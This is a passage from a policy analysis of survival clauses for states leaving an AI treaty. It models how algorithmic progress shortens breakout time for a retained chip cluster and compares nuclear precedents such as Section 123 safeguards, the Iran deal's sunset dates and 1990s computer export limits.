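The argument about a software-only acceleration depends largely on whether researchers need ever more chips to find better methods. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) describes work by a team at the University of Chicago's XLab that sorted past advances into those that help at any scale and those that help only with a lot of compute. The team then tested several on a small version of GPT-2 with about 165 million weights. Three advances that work at any scale together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. The Transformer,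 which needs scale, cuts it by a factor of 10 to 50 in large models. Josephson estimates that advances that need scale account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain.

A method can also look useless until models are large enough. Multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs, offered little benefit when researchers first tested it on small models in 2019, so a laboratory with too few chips to test larger models might have discarded it. It later became important in large models.

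Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought objects that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He adds that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though fewer developers now carry out frontier-scale runs. Josephson replies that "small" experiments have grown, and that leading companies now run them on dozens or hundreds of H100s. But his team's evidence does not cover post-training or better data, and the largest model it tested was tiny.

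Josephson's reply makes a large old cluster look more dangerous. A state with 10,000 H100s could run 100 experiments at once on 100 chips each. It could also train large models. DeepSeek-V3, which Josephson cites as an example of progress under export controls, took 2.8 million chip-hours, which 10,000 chips can supply in 12 days. The compute bottleneck would mainly keep such a state from advances that need far more chips than it has.

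*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* includes an extreme version of that limit:

C = min(A, T)·T

where C is capability, A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. Once A exceeds T, better methods add nothing until compute grows. A departing state's capability would stop rising at T², then fall as its chips failed. If this were close to the truth, the cluster's absolute value would have a ceiling, and a long survival period would be much easier to justify.

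METR saw no significant bottleneck at Anthropic, but Anthropic's computing power was growing, and the company redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The finding therefore gives little idea of what would happen if the stock of chips were frozen. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental compute, but the results were inconclusive.

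If Josephson is right, a survival clause that restricts chips would slow both research and training, because chips are a scarce input to both. If Davidson is right, restricting one state's chips would achieve less, because a state with a good model and a modest cluster could make much of the progress by itself, and so could other groups with modest clusters.

In either case, a clause that banned only large training runs would still allow experiments, which are an important use of compute. Only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and most of the rest went into experiments. A departing state could run experiments during the survival period, then switch every chip to training when the period ended. It could also use the model it kept as a research workforce. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform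 at any one time in August. The cluster in the worked case can run 625 copies of its model, so each copy would have to serve 48 agents to match that number. This seems feasible, though it would leave no chips for experiments.

### Breakout time at tenfold and sixtyfold

The next table uses the same cluster and prohibited system as the worked case, with chips failing at a rate of 0.04 a year. The last column gives the time until the system needs less than 10^24 FLOP, the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft.

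| Yearly gain in efficiency | Run at exit | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | Within the limit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 289 days | 295 days | 301 days | 313 days | Never |
| 3 times | 289 days | 170 days | 100 days | 35 days | 4 years and 2 months |
| 10 times | 289 days | 93 days | 30 days | 3 days | 2 years |
| 60 times | 289 days | 38 days | 5 days | 2 hours | 13 to 14 months |

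If progress is tenfold a year, a two-year clause with a fixed FLOP limit stops prohibiting the system on the day the clause ends. If progress is sixtyfold a year, it stops ten months earlier. A system ten times larger would fit within the limit after three years at the slower rate, or 20 months at the faster one.

A two-year ban on large training runs would still gain time if inspectors could enforce it without relying on that limit. Without a ban, a state with tenfold progress would do best to wait three months and then train for five, finishing about eight months after exit. The ban would delay that finish by 16 months, or by nearly 18 months with sixtyfold progress.

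But the state could then finish the run almost as soon as the ban ended. Other governments have most of a year to detect and stop a run of 289 days, but they would have only three days in one case and two hours in the other. At sixtyfold progress, the run would not even require the restricted cluster, because the 16 H100s that the draft lets anyone keep unmonitored could complete it in 50 days.

The cluster's relative value can fall very quickly over the same two years. If the departing state and its rivals use the same methods, the cluster's share of the world's effective compute still takes two years to fall by 90%. If the departing state's methods improve threefold a year while its rivals' improve tenfold, the share falls by 90% in 12 months. If the rivals' methods improve sixtyfold a year, it takes seven months.

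Unequal access is likely while companies guard their methods. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report partly because the details could show others how to go faster. A model kept after exit would also lose its lead faster. If the whole frontier moved 1.9 times as fast as Epoch AI's 14 points a year, the best model at exit would be 27 points behind after one year instead of two.

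However, a single leak can let a state that has fallen behind catch up. After two years of threefold annual progress, its methods would be about 11 times less efficient than those of rivals progressing tenfold a year. If it stole the rivals' methods and they worked on its chips, it would close that gap at once. A military planner who had stopped worrying about the state's old cluster after a year would have to treat it as a threat again.

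### Changes during the notice period

All these times start on the day of exit, but under Scher and colleagues' draft, a state gives notice 12 months earlier. If the run would take 289 days when the state gives notice, then by the time the withdrawal took effect it would take 30 days with tenfold progress, or five days with sixtyfold. Most of the shortening would happen before a survival period began.

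The long notice period still protects members better than a survival clause would, because the state remains bound by everything in the treaty, including inspections and limits on research, until the period ends. The danger is relying on an old assessment. If inspectors judged at the start of the notice year that a cluster needed three years to produce a prohibited system, then with progress of tenfold a year it would need less than four months by the end. Inspectors would have to repeat the assessment just before the state leaves.

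Finke's four-month notice period leaves less time for methods to change. Over those four months, the 289-day run would shrink to 136 days if progress were tenfold a year and to 75 days if it were sixtyfold. A short notice period also gives members less time to respond, so drafters cannot solve the problem just by shortening it.

A 12-month notice period is already long by the industry's standards. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He called this "very substantial", because only a few months usually separate the leading American companies, and their lead over Chinese developers rarely exceeds six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A year's notice could therefore last as long as the American lead over China.

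Amodei also wants a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help build the next one. Anthropic's own rule requires 14 days, with an exemption for safety work. An AI treaty with such a rule would slow its members' research but not that of a state that had left, unless the survival clause included the rule.

### If progress stalls

Acceleration may also fade. Anthropic has described a future in which progress levels off or runs short of energy and chips, though it considers this unlikely because it has seen no flattening so far. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explains that a spurt could end if AI speeds up only the easiest parts of research, because the other parts would then limit overall progress. Some improvements also have low ceilings. For example, a program that already runs at half of a chip's maximum speed can become at most twice as fast. Politics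 can slow progress too. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

If methods stopped improving but chips did not, the relative decline would be unchanged, because rivals could keep buying better chips. Two years would therefore still be about right for a government concerned with military or economic balance. A government concerned about the prohibited system would have to wait for the existing chips to fail, and the embargo would have to hold until then.

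If the stall extended to the world's stock of chips, relative value would also last for roughly the chips' working life. The treaty's own restrictions could have this effect. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says its figures would probably change if companies coordinated on a slower pace. If METR is right that AI causes about 80% of a twofold speed-up, barring AI from this research would slow progress to about 1.2 times its earlier pace, so methods would still improve.

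A twenty-year period would work only if methods stopped improving almost completely, and early enough. At a failure rate of 0.04, chip failures take 27 years to cancel out one year of threefold progress and 58 years to cancel out one year of tenfold progress. If the state made one year of tenfold progress after exit and no further progress, its training run would still take only 64 days when a twenty-year clause ended.

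## Fixed periods compared with conditions that end an obligation

Each of the fixed periods tested so far fails under some plausible rate of progress. Drafters could instead end the restrictions when a condition that inspectors can observe is met, such as the destruction of the last restricted chip or the release of a public model as good as the state's own. Nuclear agreements have used both approaches.

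### Safeguards that follow the material

The United States generally needs a cooperation agreement with the buyer before it exports significant nuclear material or equipment. Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act, in Title 42 of the U.S. Code, sets the terms. The buyer must guarantee safeguards (inspections and record-keeping that would reveal any diversion to weapons) for as long as the items remain under its "jurisdiction or control". This duty applies "irrespective of the duration of other provisions in the agreement", and it continues even if the agreement ends.

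Section 123 therefore requires a survival clause with no date. The buyer's duty lasts until the items leave its control, so the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. Atomic Energy Act Section 123 At a Glance* slightly overstates the safeguards by describing them as perpetual. By January 2019 the United States had 26 of these agreements, covering 49 countries plus Taiwan and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which carries out nuclear inspections. Many governments will evidently accept an open-ended duty in return for something they want.

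The guarantee also covers plutonium and other special nuclear material that the buyer produces with the imported items. An AI version could cover models that a state trains on restricted chips. It would be harder to enforce, because inspectors can measure plutonium but may be unable to prove that a model was trained on those chips.

The United States can also demand its exports back if the buyer explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement with the IAEA. However, countries with nuclear weapons do not have to grant this right, and the president can waive any of the requirements. The states with the largest AI programmes would also be well placed to refuse such terms.

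The IAEA's rules for ending safeguards depend on the physical state of the material. Under paragraph 11 of *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972), the IAEA's template for agreements with members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, safeguards end when the agency determines that the material has been consumed, has been diluted until it is useless for any relevant nuclear activity, or has become "practicably irrecoverable". Safeguards also end when the material moves abroad and the receiving state takes responsibility for it. The physical test still needed more detail, and *A Proposal for Technical Criteria for Termination of Safeguards*, by IAEA officials Fattah and Khlebnikov, later suggested how to apply it to discarded material.

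Some of these tests would work for chips. Inspectors can watch a chip being shredded or confirm that it has arrived in another country. Dilution has no good equivalent, because a chip that is too slow to matter at exit may become useful again as methods improve. None of the tests would work for model weights, because nobody can establish that the last copy is gone.

Under paragraph 26 of the template, the safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so its rules on material lapse when the state leaves. The guarantee under Section 123 would continue, because it comes from the sale, not the treaty. Countries that export AI chips could attach a similar condition to each sale. The condition would still bind a buyer that later left an AI treaty, but it would not cover chips the buyer made or smuggled in.

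### The Iran deal's staged dates

The *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (E3/EU+3 and Iran, 2015), usually called the Iran nuclear deal, relied mainly on dates to end obligations. Iran made the deal with the United States, China, Russia, France, Germany, Britain and the European Union. These were some of its main time limits.

| Duration | Restriction on Iran |
|---|---|
| 10 years | Enrichment capacity of no more than 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges, its oldest type |
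| 15 years | Uranium enriched to no more than 3.67%, with a stockpile of no more than 300 kg |
| 20 years | Surveillance of key centrifuge parts |
| 25 years | Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate |

American negotiators wanted Iran's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough material for one bomb, to stay at a year or more. According to the Crisis Group, it had been a few weeks. An American statement reported by Common Dreams (2015) applied the same one-year test to Iran's research on new centrifuges during the first ten years.

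Critics objected that breakout time would fall sharply as the limits expired. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* estimated that it would fall to about ten weeks in year 13 and less than three weeks in year 16, without any violation. From the ninth year, Iran could build 200 centrifuges of each of two advanced types every year. The paper estimated that one type was five times as fast as an IR-1 and the other 17 times as fast, so each year's production would equal 4,400 IR-1s. By year 16 the total would equal 35,200 IR-1s, about seven times the original limit. The cap on the stockpile would also have ended, so Iran could start from a much larger stock of enriched uranium.

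These figures depend partly on Iranian officials' claims about the faster machine, but President Obama had a similar worry, saying that by years 13 to 15 breakout times "would have shrunk almost down to zero". The Carnegie Endowment (2015) also warned that Iran could emerge from the restrictions with capabilities it had advanced under them. A departing state that was free to do AI research during a survival period would pose the same problem.

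The deal's defenders replied that arms control agreements often have end dates. Brookings cited the ten-year Moscow Treaty of 2002 and the 15-year START treaty, and argued that few states would voluntarily give up an activity forever. The National Interest's *Iran and the Nuclear Sunset Clauses* pointed out that the alternative was no agreement and no special limits. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Nuclear Deal 'Sunset' Gets Scrutiny* added that monitoring would outlast the limits on enrichment by five years at centrifuge factories and ten years at uranium mines. This monitoring would give other governments some warning, though it would not restore the one-year breakout time.

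Most of the dates in the Iran nuclear deal were never properly tested, because the United States left the deal in May 2018 and Iran began to breach it in July 2019. The European Union was due to lift its remaining nuclear sanctions in October 2023 but kept them, according to The Iran Primer's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal*. Governments can easily verify a date, but they can still disregard it if they no longer trust each other.

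In 2026 the United States and Iran were again bargaining over how many years a pause in uranium enrichment should last. In April the United States asked for 20 years and Iran offered a single-digit number, according to NDTV Profit's *US Seeks 20-Year Freeze On Iran Uranium Enrichment*. By June Iran was offering about ten years, and NDTV's *Uranium Ban To Site Closures* mentioned 15 as a possible compromise. The midpoint between two demands does not necessarily correspond to any technical change. News.ru's *Раскрыты новые детали переговоров США и Ирана* reported a more flexible American proposal, under which any violation would lengthen the pause.

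The one-year breakout target would be more useful for an AI agreement than the fixed dates. In the worked case, a state with 10,000 H100s at exit could train the prohibited system in 289 days. For training to take a year, inspectors would have to limit the state to about 7,900 working chips. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, that limit would have to fall to about 880 chips after two years and 33 after five. An AI agreement with a fixed breakout target would therefore have to tighten its limits every year, whereas Iran's limits loosened in stages.

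### Export limits that kept rising

The United States has also revised a limit as technology improved. In the 1990s, American companies needed a licence to export computers above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The government repeatedly raised that speed.

| Date | Limit (MTOPS) | Exports covered |
|---|---|---|
| Until January 1996 | 1,500 | Most |
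| From January 1996 | 2,000 | Most |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | To countries such as China and Russia |
| Just before January 2002 | 85,000 | To countries such as China and Russia |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | To countries such as China and Russia |

The early figures come from testimony to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2000) and the later ones from GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, including GAO's *Export Controls* (2002). The series is approximate because the rows do not all cover the same buyers, but the last limit is 95 times the limit six years earlier.

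The limit was hard to keep up to date. The president announced a limit of 28,000 in August 2000, but it did not take full effect until the next fiscal year because Congress required a waiting period. *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter in a government report on export controls, counts another major adjustment in that fiscal year. In January 2002, the limit for China and Russia more than doubled, to almost seven times the one announced 17 months earlier.

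GAO reported that MTOPS, the controls' unit of measurement, was also no longer a valid measure of performance, and that the controls were ineffective because countries could link weaker computers into clusters. A limit on training compute has a similar weakness if a state can combine several small clusters for one run.

GAO also disputed the reasons for raising the limits. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) criticised the study behind the 1996 change for lacking evidence that such computers were already available worldwide. In 2002 the Bush administration defended another increase by arguing that other countries would supply the machines if the United States did not. GAO found that increase inadequately justified too, according to IT World Canada's *GAO*. If a treaty ended restrictions once equivalent technology was available elsewhere, its members could likewise disagree about what counts as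 available.

The export limits rose because they were meant to protect an American military lead, and computers that everyone could buy no longer contributed to it. A training limit meant to keep anyone from building a prohibited system has to fall as training methods improve.

Delay would therefore do more harm with a training limit than with an export limit. When the government was slow to raise an export limit, computer makers had good reason to complain because the limit was too strict and they were losing sales. If a treaty body is slow to lower a training limit, the limit is too lax, and AI developers benefit from the delay. With threefold annual progress, the limit would be 1.7 times too high after six months and 27 times too high after three years, the interval between review conferences in Scher and colleagues' draft.

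### Conditions for relaxing limits on everyone

Finke has published the most direct analysis of exit conditions for an AI agreement. It concerns when to relax limits for all parties, not how long the limits should bind a state that has withdrawn. None of the arms control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed sets criteria that would end the whole treaty once parties met them.

Finke scores possible conditions, by qualitative judgement, on how accurately they track the danger, how easily parties can verify them, how much sovereignty they preserve, and whether they have worked before. Finke gives the most weight to accuracy, followed by sovereignty. A fixed date scores high on verifiability and precedent but low on accuracy, and developers can spend the last months before it preparing to race ahead. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness is the only condition that scores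 high on accuracy, but it has little precedent and is harder to verify. A lack of AI accidents is easier to verify, but someone who wanted the restrictions to continue could deliberately cause accidents.

Finke recommends combining a fixed period with conditions. The limits would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. If the parties could not agree on those conditions in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The Existential Risk Observatory has proposed using a condition to start an obligation, with a pause that would begin when AI safety institutes judge the risks unacceptable.

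Under a survival clause, inspectors only have to assess one state's chips and models, not whether the whole world is ready for advanced AI. But Finke's concern about sovereignty is more serious here, because the departing state would have no vote on whether it had met the condition, and the members might never agree to release it.

One treaty in Finke's survey, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, does apply a condition to a departing state. A state that tries to leave during an armed conflict remains bound until the conflict ends. No state has used the treaty's withdrawal clause, and no state with nuclear weapons has signed the treaty, so it is weak evidence of what a great power would accept.

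### Five designs for an AI agreement

These judgements assume that inspectors still have access after the state leaves, except in the last design, which needs access only before exit.

| Design | Verifiability | Room for manipulation | Likely acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate periods for chips and weights | Good for chips, poor for weights | Moderate | Good |
| Minimum period, then a technical review | Good for chips, weaker for methods | High on both sides | Fair, if the clause has a final date |
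| Compute limit that falls on a schedule | Worse every year | Moderate | Poor over long periods |
| Release once an equal model is openly available | Good for the public model, weaker for the state's own | High | Good |
| Removal of chips before exit | Good for declared chips | Low, apart from hidden chips | Poor among great powers |

A treaty could set separate periods for chips and weights because they lose value at different rates. The Iran deal is a precedent, since it set different dates for centrifuges, uranium and monitoring. But inspectors can check how a state uses its weights only by watching the chips that run them. If chip inspections ended first, nobody could enforce the remaining rules on weights. Inspections could continue after the limits on use had ended, as they would have done in Iran. These inspections would not need new technology, because inspectors can count chips and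 install cameras, as Scher and Thiergart point out. The drafters would still have to guess how long both periods should be.

A minimum period followed by a review would reduce the guesswork. In the worked case, growth in the world's chip stock was the main reason the cluster lost relative value as fast as it did. Reviewers could measure that growth after two years, then release the cluster if its share of the stock had collapsed or keep the restrictions if chip production had stopped. Reviewers concerned with absolute value, however, might never find a reason to release it.

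Both sides could manipulate a review. Members could keep a rival under restrictions for commercial reasons, and the departing state could conceal how much its methods had improved. The rule for a deadlock would therefore be important. Under the Iran deal, some sanctions were due to end after eight years or once the IAEA concluded that all of Iran's nuclear material was in peaceful use, "whichever is earlier". The date protected Iran in case the IAEA never reached a conclusion. An AI clause with the wording "whichever is later" would protect the members instead. A state would be more likely to accept that if the clause also set a final date, but then the drafters would again have to choose a number of years.

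A falling compute limit would avoid the delays that affected computer exports, because each reduction would happen automatically. The main difficulty is checking compliance. Scher and Thiergart suggest that data centres keep records of their chips' work, so that inspectors can confirm that too little unexplained time remains for a prohibited run. A run of 10^24 FLOP would take 0.8% of the computing 10,000 chips can do in a year, so inspectors would have to account for 99.2% of the cluster's time. If a limit set at that level fell by two-thirds each year, they would have to account for 99.997% after five years.

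Smaller clusters would also start to matter. The notes to the web version of Scher and colleagues' draft (on If Anyone Builds It) suggest that data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy to find, while those with fewer than 100 may be quite hard to find. A state might accept a falling limit for two years but would probably refuse one that eventually prohibited ordinary scientific work.

Lifting the restriction on a model once an equally capable one is public would do other states little harm, and the departing state should like this rule too. But that state could end the restriction by publishing its own weights, which would spread the danger the clause was meant to contain. Drafters would have to specify that a public model doesn't count if the departing state had released it or helped to build it.

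The state could also make its model do badly in the comparison, so that a weaker public model appeared to match it. Scher and Thiergart describe secure hardware that might prove that inspectors were testing the right model, but they doubt that existing chips could withstand tampering by a well-resourced state. Tests of what models can do are also still immature. If the members stopped frontier development, public models might not match the state's for many years, which would make the restriction almost permanent.

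Removing the chips before exit, as Scher and colleagues propose, gives the most protection, and compensation would probably make it easier to accept. Under the Iran deal, Iran could sell its excess enriched uranium abroad at international prices in return for natural uranium. Buying the 10,000 H100s in the worked case would cost about $260 million at Epoch AI's 2025 price, or about $310 million at the mid-2025 price from If Anyone Builds It. A coalition that included the United States or China could easily afford either. But money may not be enough. In the April 2026 talks, Iran resisted sending its highly enriched uranium abroad and suggested diluting it at home under supervision.

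Slower connections between chips might be an AI equivalent of dilution. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast internal links but very slow links to anything outside. Such a group could run language models for users but could not exchange data fast enough to join a large training run. A state might accept this more readily than losing its chips.

The protection would weaken as methods improved. After five years of threefold annual progress, one isolated group of 128 H100s could train the system prohibited in the worked case in about three months. The state could also restore the fast links if it expelled the inspectors.

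### If the state ignores the clause

One objection to survival clauses is that a government that leaves the treaty to build a prohibited system could expel inspectors on its first day outside it, so the clause would bind only states that were not dangerous. This objection is strong against any design that leaves the state with working chips.

However, a state may leave for other reasons, such as a dispute over costs or fear of a rival outside the treaty, and may still want to trade with the members. Finke expects great powers to comply with an AI agreement mainly to protect their reputation, and notes that reputation matters more when states continue to gain from trade. Iran's behaviour gives this some support, since Iran did not begin to breach the nuclear deal until 14 months after the United States left. But Iran had not itself withdrawn, and it still hoped for benefits from the other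 parties.

Under a survival clause, a state that expels inspectors after leaving the treaty commits a breach, which gives members an early warning and a legal basis for sanctions. Without the clause, the state may lawfully send inspectors home, and other governments have to guess why. The IAEA similarly defines the objective of its safeguards as detecting diversion in time and deterring it through the risk of early detection.

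A warning helps only if members have time to act on it. In the worked case, they would have 289 days if the state expelled inspectors and started training at exit. After two years of threefold algorithmic progress a year, and allowing for chips that had failed by then, they would have 35 days, just over the 30 days the Iran deal allowed for resolving a dispute. With tenfold progress a year, they would have three days, too few for sanctions to have any effect before training finished.
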